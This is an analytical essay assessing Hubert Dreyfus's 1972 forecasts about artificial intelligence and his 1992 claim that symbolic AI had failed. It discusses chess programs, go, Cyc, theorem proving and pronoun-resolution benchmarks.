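# Hubert Dreyfus's 1992 Assessment of His Own 1972 Predictions about Artificial Intelligence

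## What Dreyfus predicted in 1972

Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017) was an American philosopher and one of the earliest academic critics of artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to make computers do things that take intelligence when people do them. In the 1960s he taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), then one of the main centres of AI research. He came to AI from the philosophy of Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that people understand the world first by coping with it and only later, if at all, by describing it. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) Dreyfus argued that AI was already close to its limits. MIT Press reissued the book in 1992 as *What Computers Still Can't Do*, with a new introduction in which he declared that events had proved him right. He had committed himself to much more in some of his 1972 predictions than in others, which affects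 how that claim should be judged.

### The field and its promises

Nearly all the work that Dreyfus examined was symbolic AI, meaning programs that represent the world as explicit facts and reason over them by explicit rules. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote the best-known examples with their colleague J. C. Shaw. Their Logic Theorist of 1957 proved 38 of 52 theorems from a standard work of mathematical logic. It searched by trial and error, guided by heuristics, rules of thumb that often shorten a search but sometimes fail. Their next program, the General Problem Solver, compared the present state with the goal, looked for an action that would reduce the difference, and made removing any obstacle to that action its next goal. Newell and Simon illustrated the idea with a parent who has to get a son to nursery school. The school is some distance away, so the parent needs a car, but the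 car needs a battery. A repair shop has batteries, and the parent can reach the shop by telephone.

A neural network, by contrast, is a program of many simple connected units that learns from examples, without anyone writing down the facts or rules. Each unit adds up the signals it receives, weighted by the strengths of its connections, and passes on a result. When the network's output is wrong, a training procedure slightly changes those strengths to reduce the error. Small networks existed by the late 1950s, but the field's agenda and promises centered on symbolic programs.

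In a 1957 talk, which he and Newell published the next year, Simon said there were now machines "that think, that learn and that create". He predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. He also expected computers to compose music of real aesthetic value, a prediction Dreyfus quoted in 1965 but left out in 1972. Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, predicted in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

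By then Dreyfus had already attacked AI research. According to Brey (2001), the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, recruited him through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there, to evaluate Newell and Simon's work. Dreyfus gave a talk in August 1964 and then wrote a RAND paper, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). In it he described the same pattern in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, where early, dramatic success was followed by unexpected difficulty. He traced the difficulty to three human abilities that he thought digital programs lacked. The first was "fringe consciousness", such as a chess player's background sense of the whole board, which draws attention to a promising area before the player starts counting out moves. The others were telling the essential from the accidental, and tolerating ambiguity without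 first listing every possible meaning. The title compares AI researchers to alchemists, whose early success in distilling quicksilver kept them trying for centuries to turn lead into gold. By Dreyfus's account, computer scientists at a RAND meeting on the paper called it "sinister", "dishonest" and "hilariously funny".

The 1972 book added a philosophical explanation based on context, the body and human needs. What a knife means, for example, depends on whether one is in a kitchen, an operating theatre or a fight. A symbolic program can identify the situation only by picking out the relevant features, but what counts as relevant depends on a wider context, which the program must identify in the same way. Dreyfus called this a regress of contexts. He thought people escape it because they are always already in a situation, which they carry over from the moment before and update. Their bodily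 skills and needs make some facts matter and let the rest go unnoticed. He argued that a programmer could not stop the regress by writing the needs down, because people find out what they wanted partly by getting it, and whole cultures revise what they want. The argument has force against a machine that must be given its facts and rules. Dreyfus assumed that all existing programs worked this way, writing that no other data-processing techniques existed "at present besides the accumulation of facts".

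### Four areas, five forecasts

To turn the philosophy into predictions, Dreyfus sorted intelligent activity into four areas and gave each the kind of program that suited it.

| Area | What marks it | Examples | Kind of program |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Associationistic | Meaning and situation do not matter | Word-by-word translation; mazes solved by trial and error | Decision tree, list search, template |
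| II. Simple formal | Meanings are explicit and independent of the situation | Tic-tac-toe; theorems with a mechanical proof procedure; reading a typed page | Algorithm |
| III. Complex formal | As II in principle, but too large to calculate out | Chess; go; theorems with no mechanical proof procedure | Heuristics that prune the search |
| IV. Nonformal | Meaning and situation matter and are not explicit | Riddles; translating natural language; recognising varied and distorted patterns | None |

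In the 1965 RAND paper, Dreyfus had classed checkers, which Arthur Samuel's program played well, as programmable and chess as not programmable. In 1972 he used Samuel's program as an example of what heuristics could do in Area III, which also included chess. He had also softened his verdict on that area from not programmable to partly programmable.

Five forecasts follow in the book's conclusion (pp. 197–217).

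1. Of the field as a whole, Dreyfus wrote that "further significant progress" was "extremely unlikely". He meant both of its branches, the programs that copied the steps of human thinking and those that sought the same results by any means. This is a judgement of probability, which he drew from the field's record and softened with a "seems". It also has an exception: fifteen pages later he expected progress in Area II.

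2. Complex formal tasks such as chess, go and hard theorem proving are "only partially programmable". Heuristics in this area were "bound, sooner or later, to run into difficulties", but just how far they could go first was "an empirical question". This is the most cautious of the five.

3. Nonformal tasks are "totally intractable". Here Dreyfus claimed impossibility in principle, and no forecast in the book is stronger. The exact claim is that "discrete techniques", meaning step-by-step operations on separate, definite items, cannot "reproduce directly adult behavior". Both "directly" and "adult" leave some room.

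4. There can be "no piecemeal breakthrough to fully formed adult intelligent behavior" in any single kind of performance. Each skill, Dreyfus held, rests on the whole human way of being in the world, so nobody can build one skill without the rest. He called that whole "unprogrammable in principle using presently conceivable techniques", a phrase whose second half takes back a good part of the first. His list of such skills includes game playing, which sits badly with the open question in the second forecast.

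5. A machine that could use a natural language and recognise complex patterns "would have to have a body". The wording is firm but the evidence thin, as Dreyfus half admitted: he was generalising from "the only being" known to manage it.

Dreyfus also left open several routes to machine intelligence. The book argued against attempts to program "fully formed Athene-like intelligence", a reference to the goddess who sprang full-grown from the head of Zeus. He called the question of whether a computer could start like a child and learn "beyond present psychological understanding and present computer techniques". He doubted it could, because the psychologist Jean Piaget's work suggested to him that learning needs the same abilities as mature intelligence, but he did not rule it out. He allowed that "nondigital automata" might, in the long run, be in a situation as people are. In a note, he also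 granted that a digital computer could simulate the physics of the brain, and so human behaviour "indirectly". Much of the later argument over his record is about how far this large concession extends.

Dreyfus recommended that people and computers work together in the short run. He wrote that a chess player who picked out the interesting area and let a machine count out the moves "would be a formidable opponent". He cited Semi-Automated Mathematics, a program that had solved an open problem in lattice theory, a branch of algebra. A mathematician had chosen the starting formulas and deleted the distracting ones.

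### The quarrel over amateur chess

Dreyfus's best-known "prediction" is not among the five. In 1965, surveying the chess programs of the day, he wrote that "still no chess program can play even amateur chess". He added in the same sentence that the world championship was only two years away, a jab at Simon's timetable. Soon afterwards he lost to a program written by Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at MIT, which became known as MacHack VI.

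Dreyfus's game against the program can be dated to within about ten weeks. Work on the program began in mid-November 1966, according to Greenblatt, Eastlake and Crocker in *The Greenblatt Chess Program*. CASTAC's *MacHack VI*, a history based partly on interviews with Greenblatt, places Dreyfus's loss before the program's first tournament, which opened on 21 January 1967. Greenblatt recalled the same order of events in 2005, in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Richard Greenblatt*, though he had told an interviewer in 1992 that he was not in the room. The database page *Mac Hack VI (Computer)* lists the game under 1967, with Dreyfus losing in 37 moves. If the year is right, he played it in the first three weeks of January. According to *MacHack Attack*, the program was in trouble but kept checking Dreyfus's king until it could force an exchange of queens, and it later checkmated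 him in the middle of the board.

The newsletter SIGART then printed the game, and its only comment was the phrase about amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that he had stated a fact and made no prediction. When the writer Alvin Toffler repeated the story in *Future Shock*, Dreyfus answered in note 45 of the 1972 book that his sentence had merely given "a correct report of the state of the art" in 1965.

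Dreyfus is right about the sentence itself, which is in the present tense and appears under the heading "Signs of Stagnation", in a review of existing programs. Whether what it reported was correct depends largely on how weak an amateur one has in mind. An MIT student program could beat amateurs by 1962, according to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*. But Greenblatt, who read printouts of a later match involving that program, was "just horrified by the play", and Kuck (1968), in *R68-23 The Greenblatt Chess Program*, called Greenblatt's the first program "to play a creditable amateur tournament game". Dreyfus called himself "a rank amateur"; *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* (2017), written by a chess coach, calls him "simply a beginner".

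Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT's AI laboratory who says he arranged the game, did not accept the defence. In a draft memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), he asked whether Dreyfus would have written the sentence had he known that a strong program was about to appear. Papert thought it fair to read the sentence as a prediction, since it was there to support a conclusion about the future. Dreyfus had also written in 1965 that "significant developments" in the two difficult areas, chess included, must await "computers of an entirely different sort". Papert applied this claim to Greenblatt's program. If the program was not significant, because it fell short of a world champion, then Dreyfus had not shown that researchers were deluded in hoping for ordinary human competence. If it was significant, his way of locating the limit had failed, and no one had reason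 to trust it elsewhere.

I would not count the amateur-chess sentence against Dreyfus, but Papert's dilemma is a valid objection to the forecast in the same paper and to the 1972 book.

Dreyfus wrote that MacHack had improved gradually but "seems to have reached a point of saturation", and that this was "just what one would expect" given the limits of digital computers. This is a prediction about chess, and it is easier to prove wrong than the sentence people usually quote.

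### How to score forecasts without dates

Dreyfus judged Simon's prediction a failure because its ten years passed without a computer becoming chess champion. Dreyfus's own five forecasts can't be judged this way because none has a deadline. A claim that progress is "extremely unlikely" can fail at any time but can never be conclusively confirmed, so any assessment of it needs a date. The obvious dates are 1992, when Dreyfus announced his own result, and the end of 2026.

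How to judge a forecast also depends on whether it concerns a method or an ability. The first, second and fourth mostly concern methods, specifically the programming techniques of 1972. Dreyfus would still be right about the first if symbolic AI stalled and a quite different technique then succeeded. The fifth concerns an ability, so any machine that has that ability without a body refutes it, whatever method its makers used. The third falls between the two. It covers digital computers in general, not just the "symbol systems" Dreyfus later wrote about, so evidence about symbol systems alone should not count as confirming it.

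Each forecast needs a test that it could have failed. *AI prediction case study 2*, a later assessment of Dreyfus's 1965 paper by Kaj Sotala, Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh and a co-author, suggests that a good hypothesis should be "falsifiable both ways", and several of these forecasts come close to failing that standard. The first forecast would be wrong if symbolic programs made a major advance outside Area II, and the third if a digital program matched a competent adult at translating ordinary prose in context or at recognising varied and distorted patterns. The fourth would be wrong if a machine matched adults in one skill while lacking most of the others, and the fifth if a program without a body had a good command of English.

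The second prediction is the least specific, since "an empirical question" is compatible with programs playing at any level from club player to world champion. Dreyfus's explanation for it, however, could be proved wrong. He thought that chess programs needed something like "the master's way of seeing the board", with its promising and threatening areas, and that adding explicit chess knowledge would not supply it. A program that reached master strength mainly by counting out moves would show that he had misjudged what the game requires.

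## The 1992 claim that symbolic AI had failed as predicted

In the new introduction to *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) described his book as "a view of a bygone period of history", no longer one side of a live debate. He meant the period of symbolic AI, which he called "good old-fashioned AI" (GOFAI), a term from the philosopher John Haugeland. He thought it clear "to all but a few diehards" that the attempt to produce general intelligence from facts and rules had failed, and he said he had held a coherent position that "predicted and explained" the failure.

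### What the claim covers

The failure of symbolic AI settles at most the first of the five 1972 forecasts, that further significant progress was extremely unlikely. Dreyfus did not say how the other four had turned out, and the collapse of one method could not show whether he was right about digital computers in general or about the need for a body.

In 1972 Dreyfus called adult intelligence "unprogrammable in principle" with the techniques then conceivable. In 1992 he granted that symbolic AI might be possible, since no one had been able to produce a "negative proof" showing otherwise. He now argued from results that the research had reached a dead end, "for the time being at least".

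The concession wasn't entirely new, since Dreyfus had already accepted that a catalogue of failures does not prove intelligent machines impossible. He did so in a letter to *The New York Review of Books* answering the philosopher Bernard Williams's review of the 1972 book, where he argued that optimists had to show that a programmer could either ignore the human context or spell it out. In *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)*, Martin and Williams (2025) read even the 1965 paper as explaining why early successes had led no further, not as proving that they couldn't. Their reading fits what Dreyfus wrote about chess better than what he wrote about nonformal tasks, which he called "totally intractable".

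Dreyfus also made the prediction well before he had most of the explanation for it. He described his work since 1965 as a "repeatedly revised attempt to justify my intuition" that symbolic AI would fail. At first he relied on the argument about context and the human situation. In 1979 he added that common sense is know-how, a practical skill rather than a stock of facts. He admitted in 1992 that this had left him without an argument against anyone who thought a programmer could write down the skill too. His brother Stuart supplied one in the 1980s, in an account of how people become experts. Beginners at chess follow rules about features such as material balance, while a grandmaster simply sees the right move, and nothing suggests that the grandmaster is still using the beginner's rules unconsciously. Critics then asked what else but rules could produce the behaviour. The brothers suggested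 that the brain might store something like holograms, an idea Dreyfus later called vague and implausible. They found a better answer in neural networks only when symbolic AI was already in trouble.

### The earlier self-assessment of 1979

Dreyfus had assessed his own predictions once before, in the introduction to the second edition, where he answered his critics more directly. Bruce Buchanan, an AI researcher, had complained that a critique published in 1972 should have covered the most recent third of the field's history. Dreyfus replied that if the complaint concerned MATHLAB and DENDRAL, he "would plead guilty". MATHLAB manipulated algebraic expressions, and DENDRAL inferred the structure of chemicals from mass-spectrometer data. Dreyfus wrote that both solved hard technical problems and competed with human experts. But he argued that they were not progress towards adaptable intelligence,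 because each worked only in a narrow domain.

This defence changes the meaning of the first forecast. In 1972 Dreyfus had predicted no further significant progress in either branch of the field, including the one that sought results by any means. A program that rivals chemists looks like significant progress in that branch. If only general techniques count, engineers could build any number of useful programs without contradicting the forecast. Dreyfus accepted one group of programs as a fair test, including Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which moved blocks with a simulated robot arm in response to typed English. If these were real progress, he wrote, they "roundly refute my charge of stagnation", and he set out to show that their methods did not generalize beyond their small artificial worlds.

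By 1992 Dreyfus described the same years differently, writing that AI "had become a flourishing research program" by the late 1960s and then "suddenly" ran into difficulties. Yet he had listed signs of stagnation in 1965, and in 1979 he still dated the serious difficulties to 1967. If the field was flourishing in the late 1960s, his first report of stagnation came too early. The discrepancy is small, but the later account favors him, because a prediction of decline looks better when the decline starts after it.

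### The evidence of failure

In 1967, Marvin Minsky expected the problem of AI to be solved within a generation, but in 1982 he told a reporter for *Science* that it was "one of the hardest" science had ever undertaken. Dreyfus used the contrast to show how the mood had changed. He got the order of events wrong, however, when he presented the 1967 forecast as a product of successes like SHRDLU, which Winograd finished only around 1971. Minsky had also given up only his timetable, not the goal.

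The failure on children's stories is better evidence, since an opponent of Dreyfus conceded the main point. At MIT in the early 1970s, Eugene Charniak tried to write a program that could answer questions about very simple stories. In one, a girl plans to buy Jack a kite, and a friend warns her that he already has one and will make her take it back. Children know that "it" means the new kite, but only because they know a good deal about presents and shops. In *Reply to Dreyfus's*, John McCarthy (1986), a founder of AI and a committed defender of symbolic methods, agreed that the common-sense knowledge problem was "indeed unsolved to this day".

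Dreyfus's clearest successful prediction concerned Japan's Fifth Generation project, which the Japanese government launched in 1982 to build computers around logical inference. Dreyfus and his brother, as he recalled, "predicted defeat". The forecast had a deadline because the project's more excited promoters expected intelligent machines within ten years. In June 1992, by his account, *The Washington Post* reported that the government was ending the project and conceding that it had had minimal impact on the world computer market. That same week, Andrew Pollack put the cost at more than $400 million in *The New York Times*. Poor sales do not quite show that the method failed, since the project also bet on special hardware that cheaper ordinary computers overtook, but it produced nothing like a thinking machine.

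Dreyfus's note on the Pentagon is less precise. He wrote that the Defense Department had spent five years and $500 million on three goals, including a self-steering truck, and had then closed the projects one by one. He was describing the Strategic Computing Initiative. In *Strategic Computing* (2002), Alex Roland and Philip Shiman put the extra spending at $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. Much of that went to chips and parallel computers, so neither sum measures what the Pentagon lost on symbolic AI.

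Dreyfus relied on one medical project, at Rockefeller University and Cornell University Medical College. Its researchers had spent years on a program to help haematologists with diagnosis and concluded that the task was very difficult and perhaps impossible. He called the case typical but cited no other medical program.

### The programs Dreyfus left out

There were other programs to choose from, such as MYCIN, a medical expert system built at Stanford in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics. An expert system applies specialists' rules to one narrow job. In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, Victor Yu and colleagues (1979) gave ten meningitis cases to MYCIN and to a group of doctors, then asked eight outside specialists to judge the treatments without knowing who or what had chosen them. The judges found 65 percent of MYCIN's choices acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 percent for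 the five Stanford faculty specialists in the trial. Ten cases is a small sample, and hospitals never used MYCIN routinely, but the result is hard to reconcile with the haematologists' pessimism.

The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called XCON to work out which parts each customer's order needed. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, report that it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. They also describe DART, a planning program that US forces used in the Gulf crisis of 1991 to schedule the transport of up to 50,000 vehicles, people and items of cargo at a time. DART produced in hours plans that had previously taken weeks. The Pentagon's research agency said that DART alone had repaid thirty years of spending on AI, though the agency was judging its own investment and may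 have overstated the return. Even so, DART came out of defence work on symbolic planning, which is hard to reconcile with Dreyfus's statement that almost all of the US defence department's AI money now went to neural networks.

Dreyfus could answer, as he had about DENDRAL, that people had decided in advance which facts were relevant. MYCIN's rules dealt with infections and contained nothing about what a patient or a hospital is. These programs therefore fit his diagnosis quite well, but they count against his forecast, because he had predicted an end to significant progress and had not limited this to progress towards common sense.

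### The bet against Cyc

Dreyfus gave a date for only one forecast about symbolic AI, and that forecast depended on the outcome of a project called Cyc. Douglas Lenat had started Cyc in 1984 at MCC, an American research consortium, to write down the knowledge that encyclopedias leave out because every reader already has it, such as the fact that when George Bush is in Washington, his left foot is there too. In a television series about computers, Lenat gave the project a 60 percent chance of success, while Dreyfus, by his own account, came across as "dubious but ill-informed". In the introduction he tried again to show why Cyc would fail, since without that argument his talk of decline might only describe a change in fashion. He concluded that the dream of "representationalist AI" would very probably be over "by the end of the century".

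His main argument concerns the relevance problem, the difficulty of finding, among all that a system knows, what matters in the present situation. Lenat himself offered a good test case: Mary saw a dog in the window, and she wanted it. To settle what Mary wanted, a symbolic program would have to classify the situation, search for facts that might bear on situations of that type, and then work out which ones bear on this one. Every added fact lengthens the search. If facts matter in combination, the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of facts, since a thousand facts make about 500,000 pairs and a million make about 500 billion. But the more people know about something, the more easily the relevant part comes to mind, and Dreyfus inferred that they do not store their knowledge as symbolic programs do. Lenat's remedy was to add "meta-knowledge", or rules about which facts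 to consult. Dreyfus answered that these were only more facts, and might make matters worse.

That last step is too quick, because a library catalogue is one more thing to store but still makes any given book faster to find. The argument is stronger when nobody can draw up the catalogue beforehand, as in Dreyfus's example of gifts. In some societies, it is insulting to return an identical present immediately but polite to give a different one later. Someone at home in a culture can even invent a new kind of gift that others recognise as exactly right only afterwards, and a database of existing customs would not contain it.

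Dreyfus likewise thought that a child who plays with water for years may learn thousands of typical cases without learning a theory. When Dreyfus and his brother Stuart made this argument earlier, McCarthy replied that calling a case typical already brings in the generality of a theory, and that they had not described how people recognise similarity. He added that people observe very little of their own brain processes, so the experience of seeing a resemblance directly doesn't prove that there are no hidden steps behind it. This is a good reply to the argument from experience, but it did not help make Cyc work.

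Cyc did not become generally intelligent. Lenat moved it into a company, Cycorp, in the mid-1990s and led the work until his death in 2023. Yuxi Liu (2025), in the essay *Cyc*, estimates that the project took about $200 million and about 2,000 person-years to assemble about 30 million assertions, and finds no evidence that it produced general intelligence. Lenat had hoped that Cyc would eventually learn by reading, but it never did so well enough to replace the people who entered knowledge by hand. Slow search was an obstacle, as Dreyfus had expected. Lenat and Gary Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, describe more than a thousand specialised reasoning modules that the engineers built to get round it. Dreyfus made the better forecast, although one failure does not refute Lenat's estimate of a 60 percent chance of success.

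His date is less accurate if "over" means that nobody was still trying. Cycorp continued well past 2000, and in 2017 the computer scientist Hector Levesque published a book that, according to 3:AM Magazine, argued for "returning to the original brief of AI research". But by then most researchers had long since turned to other approaches.

### Was symbolic AI degenerating?

Dreyfus took the phrase "degenerating research program" from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. In Dreyfus's summary, such a program begins with impressive results in a limited domain, runs into important problems that resist its methods, and stagnates, and researchers abandon it once a better alternative appears. Symbolic AI fits this description fairly well. Paul and Patricia Churchland, philosophers sympathetic to neural networks, gave a similar account in *Scientific American* in 1990, which Dreyfus quoted at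 length. They wrote that "time was on Dreyfus's side as well" and that getting at the relevant knowledge became harder as programs stored more of it.

Lakatos, however, held that a degenerating programme can recover and that a scientist may reasonably stay with one. Calling symbolic AI degenerating therefore does not support Dreyfus's further statement that there was "no reason to think it could ever succeed". McCarthy thought there was a reason. In *The rationalist approach to AI*, McCarthy (1986) accepted that the Dreyfuses had raised real problems, and he named non-monotonic reasoning as the most important change to his own approach since the late 1970s. In ordinary logic, a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. Non-monotonic logic lets a program conclude that Tweety flies because Tweety is a bird, then withdraw the conclusion when told that Tweety is a penguin. This was a new technique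 for common-sense reasoning, and it came from a field that Dreyfus regarded as stalled. McCarthy concluded that "science takes a long time", because researchers had formulated the problem in the 1950s and this idea took two decades to arrive.

Dreyfus had declared the debate over, but his book drew a lot of attention. In 1996 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published five reviews and a response from him. Strom and Darden (1996) spent twenty pages on the question in their title, *Is Artificial Intelligence a Degenerating Program?* McCarthy, in his review, doubted that Dreyfus could know whether symbolic AI had stopped making progress, since he did not claim to have read much of the recent literature. The complaint is fair, because in 1992 Dreyfus examined current symbolic work almost entirely through Lenat, whom he called "the last heir to GOFAI", and did not discuss non-monotonic logic.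 But McCarthy had no program with a four-year-old's common sense to show him.

Russell and Norvig read the same history as a success for the field. In their textbook, they list problems that the Dreyfus brothers raised, including background knowledge, uncertainty and learning, and note that standard designs now take account of them. They count this as evidence of AI's progress, not of its impossibility. This works well as an answer to the "in principle" claims of 1972. It is weaker against the verdict of 1992, because researchers met several of the criticisms by turning to probability and to learning from data, which moved them away from the method Dreyfus had attacked.

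### How much credit a sceptic earns

Even a correct forecast of failure may be worth little. Suppose someone who knows nothing about computers announces every January that AI will see no major advance that year. If a major advance comes in only one year out of twenty, this person is right 19 times out of 20. That record shows no insight, since anyone could match it by repeating the same prediction.

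The same worry applies to Dreyfus's theory, as an example with invented numbers shows. In it, Dreyfus holds that symbolic methods will never produce common sense. An optimist like Herbert Simon gives them a 20 percent chance of a breakthrough each year, and a patient researcher like McCarthy, who wrote that he had always thought AI would probably be difficult, gives them 2 percent. The probability of twenty years without a breakthrough is then 0.8²⁰, or about 1 percent, on the optimist's view; 0.98²⁰, or about 67 percent, on the patient researcher's view; and 100 percent on Dreyfus's. After those twenty years, an observer who started at even odds between Dreyfus and the optimist should be about 99 percent sure of Dreyfus. An observer who started at even odds between Dreyfus and the patient researcher should be only 60 percent sure, because 1 ÷ (1 + 0.67) is 0.6. The lack of a breakthrough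 from 1972 to 1992 was therefore strong evidence against Simon's timetable but only weak evidence for Dreyfus's view over McCarthy's.

Dreyfus also predicted where programs would get stuck. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) called his 1965 paper "astoundingly prescient" and judged him often "right for the right reasons", for instance about the trouble computers would have with ambiguity. They wrote that the experts who proposed the founding AI conference at Dartmouth in 1956 should, by any reasonable measure, have been more reliable than an outsider like Dreyfus, but he turned out to be more reliable than they were. They faulted him for pushing his predictions to extremes and for not foreseeing that researchers would develop new methods.

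Armstrong and colleagues also recommend judging a prediction only as its author first wrote it, since people tend to remember their wrong predictions as right ones. Haugeland introduced the term GOFAI in 1985, thirteen years after Dreyfus published his forecast, which covered the whole field.

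## The 1972 forecasts that Dreyfus did not score

Dreyfus did not return to the table of the four areas in his 1992 introduction, so he gave no verdict on his forecasts about complex formal tasks such as chess, nonformal tasks such as translation, breakthroughs in a single skill, or the need for a body. The 1992 scores in this report are based on what he could have known when he wrote the introduction.

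| Forecast | 1992 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, go and hard theorem proving are only partially programmable | Open, though his explanation was already failing in chess | Wrong |
| Nonformal tasks are intractable for digital computers | Mostly holding | Wrong about what the machines can do |
| No breakthrough in a single skill | Wrong for games | Wrong |
| Using language and recognising complex patterns require a body | Untested | Wrong as worded |

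### Chess and go

In January 1988, a questioner at a press conference asked Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000. "No way," he said. Ten months later, Deep Thought, which began as a graduate project at Carnegie Mellon University, beat Bent Larsen, a Danish grandmaster once ranked among the world's top ten. The machine scored 6.5 out of 8 in the tournament, and Time reported that it was less than a year old. *Deep Thought claiming Fredkin Intermediate Prize* (Hsu, 1988) reports that it performed at a rating of about 2660 on the American scale over 25 games, above the 2500 required for the prize.

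Kasparov won both games of a short match against Deep Thought in 1989, so in 1992 it was still unclear whether machines would reach the top level of chess. The evidence counted more against Dreyfus's explanation than against his forecast. He had thought that progress required something like a master's view of the board, but according to the Computer History Museum's *Embedding Software in Hardware*, the Carnegie Mellon machines used custom chips to search faster and therefore deeper. In 1992 Dreyfus repeated that good players "zero in" on one aspect of a position, and did not mention Deep Thought in that passage.

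A program of this kind tries each legal move, then each reply, and so on to a chosen depth. A formula scores the final positions on factors such as material and king safety. The program then works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking seven moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, means examining about 64 billion (35⁷) positions.

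Programmers cut this number with a method called alpha-beta pruning. Once the program finds one reply that makes a move worse than an alternative it has already examined, it skips the remaining replies, because they cannot make the move any better. Skipping them never changes the result, and the program does not have to identify the promising area first. *The implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov* (Simon and Seirawan, 1997) puts the effective number of moves at each step at four or five for Deep Blue, the IBM machine that succeeded Deep Thought. With five, a search fifteen moves deep covers 5¹⁵, or about 31 billion, positions, which is fewer than the full search covers at a depth of seven moves.

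Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½–2½ in May 1997, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*. The margin was thin, since Kasparov resigned one game that he could have drawn. Most experts had expected him to score at least four points out of six, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, an account of the rematch. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admitted telling his AI students a year earlier that computers would need many more years.

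Observers disagreed about why Deep Blue had won. An essay in the Washington Examiner credited calculation alone and called programs that imitated human thinking "a bust at chess", which is close to what Dreyfus had expected of them. Simon and Seirawan gave more credit to chess knowledge. IBM had doubled the machine's speed since Kasparov beat it in 1996, but with four or five moves to consider at each step, doubling the speed adds at most half a move of depth, and grandmasters saw a change in the quality of its play. *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997) describes how the team took the machine "to chess school". Both explanations count against Dreyfus's theory. A machine that wins by calculation does not need a master's view of the board, and he had written in 1972 that adding explicit chess knowledge "finally bogs down in too many ad hoc subroutines".

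The day after the match, Dreyfus said on the American television programme NewsHour that "everybody knew that eventually computers would win at chess", because chess is a formal game cut off from the rest of life. He added that he had said from the beginning that a computer could, in principle, play at world-champion level. The philosopher Daniel Dennett accused him of moving the goalposts, and said that an earlier edition of the book had ruled out machine chess altogether. A writer in MIT Technology Review later claimed that Deep Blue had "obliterated Dreyfus's prediction". Both critics overstated their case, since Dreyfus treated the limit of chess programs as an empirical question in the 1972 book. But he also called such games "in principle reproducible but in fact intractable" there, and in 1965 he had classed chess as not programmable, so he had not been telling readers that computers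 were bound to win.

Dreyfus might still be right about how people play chess. Daniel Dennett replied in *Higher Games* (MIT Technology Review, 2007) that nobody had yet shown Kasparov's thinking to be so different from Deep Blue's search. That dispute about human psychology doesn't affect the forecast, which was about programs.

Dreyfus's advice that people and machines should work together proved sound for a while. Hartmann (2008), in *Garry Kasparov Is a Cyborg, or What ChessBase Teaches Us about Technology*, describes how the American master Tim Mirabile prepared for a 2002 game against the grandmaster Igor Novikov. Mirabile found an old game that Novikov might repeat, in which the chess program Fritz favoured a new rook move. He tested the move, got the position he wanted, and won. Dreyfus had imagined the human picking out the interesting area and the machine working through the details,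 but in this case Fritz found the idea and Mirabile checked it.

Go fitted his account much better in 1992. It offers far more moves than chess, and nobody had a good formula for scoring a position. As late as 1998, Martin Müller, a strong amateur, gave the program Many Faces of Go 29 extra stones at the start and still won. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. A neural network in AlphaGo had learned from expert games which moves were worth considering, and the program searched mainly those. This looks a lot like zeroing in. Dreyfus had seen the need for it but doubted that a machine limited to discrete calculations could do it.

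Go programs still have odd weaknesses. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a leading program by exploiting its misjudgement of large, ring-shaped groups of stones. But he needed other software to find this weakness, and in normal play the best programs are far stronger than any human.

### Theorem proving

Computers had achieved less in mathematics by 1992. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check the many cases in their proof of the four-colour theorem, but they designed the argument themselves. Programs at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois had answered some small open questions in algebra and logic.

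In 1996 William McCune's program EQP, also from Argonne, solved a better-known problem. Herbert Robbins had asked in the 1930s whether three particular equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". EQP proved that they are, after about eight days of combining equations and simplifying the results. "Partially programmable" was still a fair description, because the program had human help. Steve Winker had already shown that deriving a simpler condition would be enough, and McCune set the limits on the search.

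In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students, and wrote the proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, produced a computer-checked proof for problem 728 on a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which concerns which products of factorials divide others. Later that year, AI systems settled far more famous questions. Dreyfus had expected a mathematician's sense of relevance to guide the machine towards an area worth exploring, but these systems can find such areas without that guidance.

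### Pronouns, translation and distorted patterns

Douglas Lenat's example from the Cyc debate shows what makes a nonformal task hard: "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." Grammatically, "it" could be the dog or the window. Readers choose the dog because people often want pets and seldom want windows. They choose the window if Mary "smashed it", or if she "pressed her nose up against it", since the glass is between her and the dog. Dreyfus argued that readers settle such cases by imagining themselves in Mary's place, drawing on their feelings and on a bodily sense of how to get closer to something behind a barrier. No program in 1992 could reliably work out what such pronouns referred to in ordinary text.

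Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern turned such sentences into a test in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), named after Terry Winograd, the source of the first example. In one item, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big. Here "it" means the trophy, but replacing "big" with "small" makes "it" mean the suitcase. Guessing gets about half the items right, and the best program in a 2016 contest scored only 58 percent. By 2019 a language model with extra training on similar questions had scored 90 percent on the standard set of 273.

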